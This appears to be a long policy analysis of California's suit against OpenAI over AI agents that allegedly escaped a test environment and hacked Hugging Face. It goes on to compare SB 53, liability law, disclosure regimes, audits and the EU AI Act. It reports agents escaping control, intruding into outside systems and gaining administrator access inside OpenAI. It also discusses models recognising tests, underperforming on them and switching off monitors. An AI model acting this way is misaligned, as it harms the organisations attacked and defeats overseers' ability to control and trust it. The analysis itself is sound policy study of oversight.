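On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* names OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unidentified defendants. The state makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance.

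According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could be deceptive and destructive, deliberately removed or left out safeguards while testing them, and used a flawed test environment without proper oversight. OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also alleges intrusions into code databases, public information websites and a foreign government's health information databases, and a separate incident in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The state would have to prove these allegations.

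The unfair-competition claim rests partly on the allegation that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own policies. The other part, according to International Business Times UK, is that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. In the complaint, the state also cites OpenAI's own warnings as evidence that it foresaw the danger, since the company had been discussing AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

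In its nuisance claim, the state argues that unsafe testing does too little good to justify the danger it poses to companies, government bodies and internet users, according to International Business Times UK. California courts do weigh harm against usefulness in this way. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the suit, says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

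The state is seeking injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. SB 53 does not let a court order either measure.

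Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also said the company would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office. Even if other laboratories have the same problem, that would not by itself excuse OpenAI, as *The T.J. Hooper* illustrates, though it may be a reason to sue them too.

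The two sides also disagree about how forthcoming OpenAI has been. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in September, while International Business Times UK reports October. The complaint refers to more than one subpoena, which could explain the difference. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI supplied only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

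International Business Times UK's report on the filing notes that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

#### Does the suit rely on SB 53?

Neither the complaint's caption nor its opening paragraphs, which outline the state's case, mention SB 53, and the $2,500 penalties come from the Unfair Competition Law. The state has therefore not brought a separate claim for SB 53's own penalty. The Act could still play a supporting role, because a plaintiff can use a breach of SB 53 to show that a business practice was unlawful without citing the Act in the caption.

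The choice of claims is consistent with the weaknesses already described. A state official had told lawmakers that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so a claim that OpenAI illegally failed to report it would have met an obvious objection. SB 53 also exempts misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law the state need only show that a practice was likely to deceive the public, even if nobody intended it to. The state can also seek injunctions under the general laws. The choice does not show that the Attorney General's office thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53, because he has not publicly ruled out using the Act and could ask to add a claim under it later.

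Both claims have weak points. OpenAI could argue that the organisations its agents attacked are separate victims, not a community, and that a risk of future attacks is not yet an interference with anyone. It could also argue that its safety statements accurately describe its general practice, and that the changes it has made leave nothing for an injunction to correct. The allegation of more than 80 losses of control would help the state answer the last argument, because it suggests a recurring problem.

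Florida has relied more heavily on general law in its suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users. The suit makes ten claims, including two for negligence, two for product liability and one for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. California did not plead negligence. That claim would have required proof of damage, and no one was reported hurt in the Hugging Face attack.

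### What each law can do before harm occurs

| Law | Who can sue | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Injured people and their families | Nothing directly, though fear of paying may make a company careful | Damages, plus punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud |
| Public nuisance | Public officials, and private people with a special injury | An order to end a serious threat to the community | An order to remove the danger or pay for its removal |
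| Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | An injunction against a practice, including one the business only proposes | Return of money, civil penalties, but no damages |
| SB 53 | Attorney General, apart from employees' retaliation claims | A penalty for breaking the framework or another duty to disclose or report | The same penalty |

Injunctions come closest to a power to stop a dangerous release. The Attorney General could argue that releasing a particular model would be an unfair business practice or a threatened nuisance, and a court could forbid the release. He would have to know about the danger beforehand and persuade a judge that it was serious and likely. A developer can publish its transparency report on the day of release, so the state might have no time to prepare a case. A judge would also be wary of relying on disputed biology tests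 to block a product used by millions.

Nuisance law has supported large remedies for industrial harm. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it while knowing the danger. The state did not have to trace the paint in each house to one company, and a similar rule would help in a case involving several chatbots. But lead paint had been poisoning children for decades before the order, and a court would not have that much time to act against a pathogen.

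### Is existing liability enough?

Opponents of a special statute can cite the suit against OpenAI as evidence that California does not need one. The state challenged the company's tests, safeguards and public promises within about four months of the attack, using laws much older than frontier AI. General law also covers small developers and models below SB 53's computing threshold, and its standard of care rises as tests improve. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes also has a reason to look for precautions that legislators have not thought of.

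Shavell (1984) argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and that it costs less to administer because courts act only when harm occurs. Both points apply to AI. But he also argued that liability deters too little when companies cannot pay for all the harm they cause or are likely to escape suit, and these points apply to AI disasters.

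Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $300 billion disaster, and that its developer could pay at most $60 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $300 million a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $60 million, or $30 million if victims could prove causation only half the time. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would cost society less than the harm it prevented, but it would cost the developer more than it saved in expected liability.

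To close this gap, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a disaster too large for any company to pay for. The company would then pay for part of the larger risk while it was still solvent. Such a rule might apply to accidents like the Hugging Face attack. But California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, proved by clear and convincing evidence, so a careless company would usually escape them. Weil's proposal would therefore require a change in the law.

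Lawsuits under general law also depend on information that developers control. According to the state's complaint, months of investigation and more than one subpoena had not produced a full list of OpenAI's incidents. A private plaintiff would have fewer resources and could not usually demand documents before suing. Under SB 53, some of this information becomes public or goes to the state, which can strengthen a later lawsuit. A jury would still decide whether the developer took enough care, possibly years after the harm.

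An injunction against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, and other developers could dispute whether the same reasoning applied to them. A statute can set one rule for all developers before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's own position lends some support to legislation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the attack, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. OpenAI may have hoped to influence the new rules or repair its reputation, but it asked for more legislation when general law already applied to it.

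## What can disclosure alone secure?

Negligence law usually applies after an injury, while SB 53 applies earlier, mostly by requiring developers to publish documents. A document makes a model safer only if the developer includes useful information, someone reads it and can compare it with something, that reader acts, and the developer then changes what it does. If each of these four steps happened 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would happen about 24% of the time.

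SB 53 is strongest at getting large developers to publish, because one that publishes no framework or transparency report risks a penalty. It does less to help readers compare what is published. They can compare a framework with its earlier version or with a competitor's, but the Act does not require developers to report in the same terms. Anything disclosure achieves beyond this depends on who reads it.

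### Who could act on what developers publish?

Customers can take their business elsewhere, but public disclosure may give them little reason to. A bank that spends millions on a model can demand test results in its contract, so the public report may add little to what it already gets. An ordinary subscriber lacks that bargaining power and will probably never open a long technical document. Neither is likely to be a victim if a stranger uses the model to make a pathogen.

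Investors can refuse to fund a careless developer, or press its board to be more careful. But they also profit from an early release, and they can lose no more than they invested, even if a disaster costs far more than the company is worth. Insurers have more reason to be strict because they would pay for part of the harm. To set a price, an insurer needs to estimate how likely a loss is and how large it would be, and a statement that the model did not reach the developer's threshold provides neither estimate. The insurer could require the full results as a condition of cover, or it could exclude AI disasters from the policy, in which case it would have no reason to read the report.

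Employees can compare the published framework with what happens at work, which no outsider can do. An engineer who sees the team skip a promised test no longer has to show that the test was important, only that the company broke a published promise. The law protects many employees who report this, but reporting an employer can still damage a career.

Legislators can change the rules for every developer at once, but they are slow. A year passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. The Attorney General can move faster, but the Act gives him almost nothing to enforce if a developer honestly reports that a model is dangerous and the developer's own framework allows its release.

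Even when a reader does act, the developer may not respond by improving its safeguards. It can also publish less next time.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known case in which disclosure seemed to work. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without showing diners the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and two months later the county began giving each restaurant a card with a letter grade. Cities within the county could choose whether to make restaurants display the card.

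In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used inspection records and confidential sales-tax data to follow 13,544 Los Angeles County restaurants from 1996 to 1998, before and after the county introduced hygiene grade cards. Owners responded to the cards, and inspection scores rose by about 5%. Diners responded too. A restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B.

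Higher scores could also mean that inspectors had become more generous. To rule this out, the two economists looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found that grading had cut them by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the 20% figure in 61% of the debates it identified.

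The original result on restaurant grading in Los Angeles has not held up well. Ho and colleagues reproduced it, then extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and collected salmonella reports going back to 1964. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, mainly from contaminated eggs, and the outbreak was already fading when grading began. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

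The original method compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California. Ho and colleagues applied it to other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading rules, and found the same "effect", a fall of roughly a quarter in both places. The effect disappeared when they let foodborne and other digestive illnesses follow different trends outside Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They wrote that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California, though not significantly relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties. That is possible, but it cannot explain why salmonella had been falling in Los Angeles since 1994, more than three years before the first grade card.

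Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is decent evidence that the cards changed how diners and owners behaved, but weak evidence that fewer people fell seriously ill. SB 53 could likewise lead to better documents and higher scores, but these would not prove that a disaster had become less likely.

Presentation also seems to matter. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online cut purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants compared with others. A warning message on the worst restaurants cut intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received a warning were also less likely to receive a second.

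Much of this does not carry over to AI. A public inspector grades every Los Angeles restaurant on one scale, and the diner who reads the card is the person who might fall ill. Under SB 53, the company tests its own model on its own scale, and the people at risk may never have used it. Even with independent inspectors, research by Ho cited by the Transparency Policy Project found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. A developer grading its own model has more reason to be generous than a health inspector does.

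### The Toxics Release Inventory

The US Toxics Release Inventory is closer to SB 53, because companies report on themselves. Since 1987 federal law has required industrial plants to report how much of each listed chemical they release, but the reporting rule doesn't limit the amounts. Reported national releases fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999, and many policymakers credited the inventory.

Journalists, investors and house buyers reacted to the Toxics Release Inventory. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that when the data were first released in June 1989, newspapers were likelier to write about companies that had reported more pollution, and companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. The companies whose shares fell most then cut their emissions more than others in their industry. *Toxic Assets* (2012) found that median house prices in affected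 areas fell by 2–3% when the government added power plants and other industries to the inventory in 1998.

It is less clear that publication caused most of the clean-up. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a Census Bureau working paper on oil refineries, links each plant's toxic releases to its other records. It finds that refineries became much cleaner largely as a by-product of conventional limits on other air pollutants. States with tougher rules on toxic chemicals also had cleaner refineries. Every company's data came out on the same day, when other news could also have moved share prices. After correcting for this, the paper finds no significant effect on oil companies' shares. Its most probable explanation for any effect of disclosure is that state and local governments used the data. The paper covers one industry, so it doesn't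 settle the question for others.

The inventory also reports releases in pounds, so anyone can rank two plants by how much benzene they release. SB 53 has no comparable unit, so readers can't rank two developers by their descriptions of biological risk.

In both cases, disclosure also worked alongside binding rules. Los Angeles restaurants had to meet a minimum hygiene standard with or without a card, and refineries had to obey pollution limits. SB 53 has no such rules behind it. If the refinery paper is right that public authorities were the readers who mattered most, this is a problem for California, because SB 53 gives its officials few powers to use what they read.

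### The general case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois, on subjects from mortgages to dog breeding. After reviewing the research, they concluded that disclosure regularly fails because it needs "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must assemble and present it, and readers must notice it, understand it and use it well. They also argued that disclosure can drive out better regulation. In their 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, they wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

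The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replied that the two had overreached and ignored many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Their own definition also limits their claim to standard information that a law requires one party to give another, such as a borrower or a patient, to help that person choose wisely.

Objections about overwhelmed readers have limited force in the case of SB 53, because most readers of its disclosures are not ordinary consumers. A few specialists at METR or the Midas Project can study every framework and publish what they find, and journalists can report it, so millions of chatbot users don't need to understand the thresholds themselves.

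The objections about lawmakers and companies apply much better to SB 53. California's legislators did not say what a summary must contain, and the companies interpret their own duty. The worry that disclosure drives out better regulation is harder to judge. SB 53 replaced SB 1047, but only after a veto, so the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law. The greater risk is that lawmakers will later treat the Act as having dealt with the problem.

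### Summaries without a common scale

SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, and a summary can be true without being useful. Early filings under two related laws are not encouraging. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines the first disclosures under AB 2013, a California law on training data that took effect at the same time as SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all filed disclosures, in varying detail. Google's brief statement covered all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini.

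The European Union also requires public summaries of training data. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a Dublin research group, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The 38 summaries it had graded mostly earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Companies may be franker about safety tests, which can be good publicity, than about training data, which they have commercial and copyright reasons to be vague about. But both disclosures come from the same companies under the same kind of legal duty.

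Voluntary reporting was already getting worse before SB 53 took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon all ranked in the middle. According to the index, this is because they want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one.

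*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. Such disclosures would satisfy SB 53, which requires only a summary of "the extent to which" evaluators were involved.

Stanford Law School describes what the Act provides as "disclosure of intent". That fits the frameworks, which record what a company plans to do, but it fits the transparency reports less well, because they must cover results. Even so, two honest reports may be impossible to compare because their results can't be converted to a common measure. One developer might report that novices with its model scored twice as high on a planning exercise as novices without it, while another reports that its model answered 65% of written questions correctly.

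### Changes that readers cannot see

Comparing a developer's current framework with its earlier versions should be easier, since they use the same vocabulary. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested this by collecting every public version he could find of 12 developers' safety frameworks, tracing 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive versions, and checking whether the developer's own account of each revision mentioned each material change.

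The accounts omitted 30% of the changes and mentioned another 34% only vaguely, for instance by naming a group of commitments without revealing that one of them had become weaker. About three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers omitted or only vaguely mentioned 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

These figures call for caution because an AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually, and no second person coded them independently. His AI checks agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether a developer had announced it. Many of the revisions also predate SB 53. The pattern does not show that anyone hid anything, since whoever writes a changelog may not know about every edit.

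SB 53 would not necessarily fix the problem. It requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but as Zhu points out, a justification explains why a framework changed without listing what changed. A company could write that it had "updated its evaluations to reflect current science" and leave readers to find out for themselves that it had removed a test.

They can discover it only if they have the old text, and the Act does not expressly require developers to keep earlier versions online. Anthropic's binding compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The framework includes a list of changes, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from its portal, so outsiders cannot check the list. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision to its voluntary policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced one of those revisions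 in full and found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes.

### Redactions

SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents when "necessary" to protect interests such as trade secrets and public safety. Some redactions are clearly justified. For example, publishing the laboratory questions that a model answered correctly, along with its answers, could help someone make a weapon.

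The developer first decides which redactions are necessary, and SB 53 does not require an official to approve that decision. Suppose Birch blacks out its 80% threshold and explains that attackers could use the figure. Readers cannot tell whether the hidden number is 80 or 20. Birch probably still has to follow the threshold, because it must comply with its framework, but a watchdog cannot detect a breach without knowing the threshold.

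The Attorney General could argue that a redaction was unnecessary and that Birch had therefore failed to publish a compliant document. The unredacted text, which Birch must keep for five years, would be the main evidence. But a well-written redaction notice gives him no reason to ask for it.

A redaction reveals more to the public than a short summary does. If Birch redacts a passage, it must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as secrecy allows. It need not mention what it leaves out of a summary, so a company that wants to avoid questions will prefer the summary.

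The redaction rule covers documents that a developer publishes. As worded, it does not apply to the internal-use summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services, so a developer could not rely on it to redact them, but could still keep them brief.

### Reports the public never sees

The state is the only outside reader of the summaries of risks from internal use. The reason given in the Act is that making this information public could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Charnock and colleagues add that if a company revealed it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel compelled to speed up too. Details of safeguards could also help a misaligned model evade them.

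These are good reasons for not publishing everything, but customers, investors, journalists and researchers cannot respond to information that is kept secret. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which assesses 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly move information out of public view. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a high-level summary, and regulators and trusted outsiders the sensitive details.

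An outsider can learn much more from access than from a summary. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have listed them in a report to the state, however honest, because it did not know about them.

### Models that recognise a test

Even complete, unredacted and comparable test results can be a poor guide to how an AI model behaves in real use, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this ability to detect tests evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), some of them researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, write in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated.

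A published failure rate can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 simulated tasks in which it could switch off a monitoring program, and it does so in 10. The developer reports a rate of 1%. If the model recognised 900 of the tasks as tests and behaved well in all of them, the 10 failures came from the other 100, a rate of 10%. If users never give it anything that looks like a test, the true rate in use could be ten times the published one.

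How often models recognise tests is uncertain, and recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models. The signs of awareness persisted when researchers rewrote the prompts, but the researchers could change these signs by altering the models' internal activity. The paper concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. These results may not apply to the closed models that SB 53 mostly concerns.

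Capability tests are also less reliable if a model underperforms when it detects them. A model that gave weak answers on a biology test could stay under its developer's threshold, and the developer would publish the result in good faith.

SB 53 does not require developers to report how often a model recognises that it is being tested. A developer that measured a recognition rate of 90% and published only the model's 1% failure rate might be making a misleading statement. A developer that never measured recognition could plead good faith, so the Act makes it slightly safer not to measure. That plea is now harder to sustain because Li and colleagues have publicly released their measuring tool, and a court might ask whether it was reasonable not to use it. Charnock and colleagues include evaluation awareness among the results they want developers to disclose for internal models.

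### The best case for disclosure

The first benefit of disclosure is that outsiders can hold a company to what it has published. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published its rules, and Zhu could count weakened promises because they were public. The penalty for breaking a framework is small for the biggest companies, but a breach can also embarrass them, and a plaintiff can use it in court.

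Writing rules down may also improve conduct before anyone reads them, because a company that must describe how it reviews safeguards needs to have a review process. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, though SB 53 gives developers less reason to expect one.

Good practice can spread from one company to another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, publishing the results of pre-release tests in a model card has become common practice. AI21 Labs' score on the Transparency Index rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. But the average score fell from 2024 to 2025, which is an argument for a legal duty. Companies that publish voluntarily can stop, but large developers can no longer lawfully stop publishing what SB 53 covers.

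Lawmakers can also learn from disclosure what to require. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie study led by Scott Singer, makes this its main argument and notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. One of the study's authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, though another author now works for the state office that receives the reports. The argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A legislature that had read three years of test summaries would be better able to write a testing standard than the one that passed SB 53.

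So far, however, lawmakers have learned most from events that the Act did not reveal, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Other states have mainly learned to require disclosure. CSIS compared laws up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had passed.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from published evidence, as they did for about 16 years from the 20% fall in hospital admissions. Researchers corrected the error because the state kept hospital records that they could re-analyse. A developer's one-paragraph summary of a biology test does not include the data needed for such a re-analysis.

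| Goal | What disclosure can do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A public set of safety rules from each large developer | Secure it | The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer publishes none |
| Some account of testing by the day of release | Secure it | Large developers must summarise their assessments and results |
| Grounds to penalise a broken promise | Secure them | Developers must follow the framework they publish |
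| Discovery of broken promises | Help | Employees can compare words with conduct, but outsiders rarely see the conduct |
| A clear history of weakened rules | Help | Developers must justify material changes but need not list them |
| Comparison between developers | Help | Specialists can compare the documents, but not results in different units |
| The spread of good practice | Help | Rivals can copy it, though most gain little from going beyond the average |
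| Better laws | Help | Lawmakers get evidence, but much of it is brief, redacted or unverified |
| Early warning about internal models | Help | The state gets summaries, and the public gets nothing |
| Results that predict how a model behaves in real use | Cannot secure them | A model may recognise the test, and developers need not check |
| A minimum level of safety | Cannot secure it | A truthful report can describe a dangerous model |
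| A halt to a dangerous release | Cannot secure it | No reader gains the power to order one |

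## Which laws and proposals would take these decisions from developers?

People who read a developer's disclosures under SB 53 cannot overrule its choices. Other laws give an auditor or a regulator some power to do so, and in November 2026 California's government proposed to take much more of that power. The table starts with the measures that take the least power from developers.

| Measure | Decision it moves | New decision-maker | Start |
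|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | None of the developer's own; they settle who counts as a qualified checker | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 May 2027, registry by 1 December 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Possibly some details of what developers disclose | An office in the state's financial regulator | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Whether the developer kept its promises | An independent auditor | 1 January 2028 |
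| EU AI Act | Whether tests, safeguards and security are good enough, and whether a model stays on the EU market | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Minimum standards, tests, emergency shutdown, and limits on AI-run research | State officials and licensed verifiers | Not law |

### California's new rules for checkers

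In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a state process for certifying *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies with the technical expertise to review models for safety risks and recommend changes. AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

Neither bill seems to require frontier developers to hire a verifier. In his order of 18 September, Newsom asked officials whether the state should require verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories, which suggests that SB 813 does not already do so. A later law could still require developers to use the bodies that these two bills recognise. The order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations, so the first certified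 one is unlikely to start work before the middle of that year.

### New York's lost ban

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *New York joins California*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's. They also removed the ban, which California's law does not contain. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

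Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. Lawmakers also adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. A start-up with no sales that spent $200 million training a model would probably have been subject to all of the original Act's duties, but it will now avoid the heavier ones.

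New York kept a rulemaking power that California lacks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. The office might require developers to state how many questions a biology test contained and how they scored it, which would help readers compare Alder with Birch. But it could hardly use a disclosure law to set the test's pass mark. If it tried to forbid Birch's release, Birch would point out that lawmakers had considered and removed a ban on dangerous releases.

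### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to write a framework or undergo yearly audits until a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also sets rules on the auditor's access to information and on publishing the results (LegiScan, summary of *IL SB0315*).

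Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from relying only on developers' own accounts to independent verification. An audit would probably have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because nobody outside OpenAI could see the evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. An auditor with access to that evidence would have had to assess it and decide what the framework required.

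The Illinois audit would do little about Birch's 80% threshold. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois modelled its law largely on those of California and New York, in which developers set their own thresholds. Like the audit that lawmakers dropped from SB 53, the Illinois audit has an outside auditor judge whether a company kept its commitments, but the company still decides what to commit to.

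The strongest objection to such audits is that developers choose and pay the auditors. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract, and it has very few other possible clients. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters.

Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that changing who pays auditors can help a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For a random group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a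 central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

Auditing AI would be harder. Gujarat had a legal limit on emissions, and a second person could repeat the measurement. Two teams that test a model for biological risk may use different questions and reach different answers, so a false report would be harder to catch. The state could still choose the auditors or pay them from a common fund.

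### What the European Union already requires

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models that companies place on the European market, wherever the companies are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model.

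SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it mitigates risk, while the EU Act requires it to mitigate the risk. Cooley leaves out this important difference when it groups parts of the EU Act with the California and New York laws as rules that generally make developers assess and disclose. Under the EU Act, the European Commission can decide that a developer's efforts fall short, and the developer can challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

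Most of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, a company still writes its own framework and chooses its own risk tiers. But it must define the tiers by what a model can do, allow a margin of safety, and justify its choices to the Commission's AI Office. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for an evaluator and found none. It may not go ahead with a model whose risk is unacceptable by its own criteria. SB 53 contains neither of the last two requirements.

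Suppose Birch also offers its model in Europe. If the Commission doubted that 80% was a sensible threshold, it could obtain access to the model and test it, using its own staff or independent experts. If the test gave it serious grounds for concern, it could tell Birch to add safeguards and, where necessary, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these instructions requests, but a company that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

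Before it makes such a request, the Commission may hold talks with the developer, who can offer its own measures. The Commission can then make these measures binding. So even in Europe, the developer is likely to be the first to propose a solution to a safety problem.

These rules already limit what the companies SB 53 covers can decide about the models they sell in Europe. A company that runs a stricter biology test for the EU has little reason to run a weaker one for California. But it could give its European customers more safeguards than its American ones. If the Commission restricted a model, the order would apply only in the EU, and the company could keep selling the model in California.

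The Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the market, so they may not cover a research model used only inside the company, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will use them.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency, proposed going further. The agency wrote it in response to Newsom's September order and consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The report is dated 16 November 2026, and Newsom announced it two days later. Its recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

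Some of the recommendations extend duties that SB 53 already contains. A developer would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The loss-of-control rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection, which lawmakers withheld from contractors in 2025. The other recommendations would take decisions about safety itself away from developers.

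#### State standards

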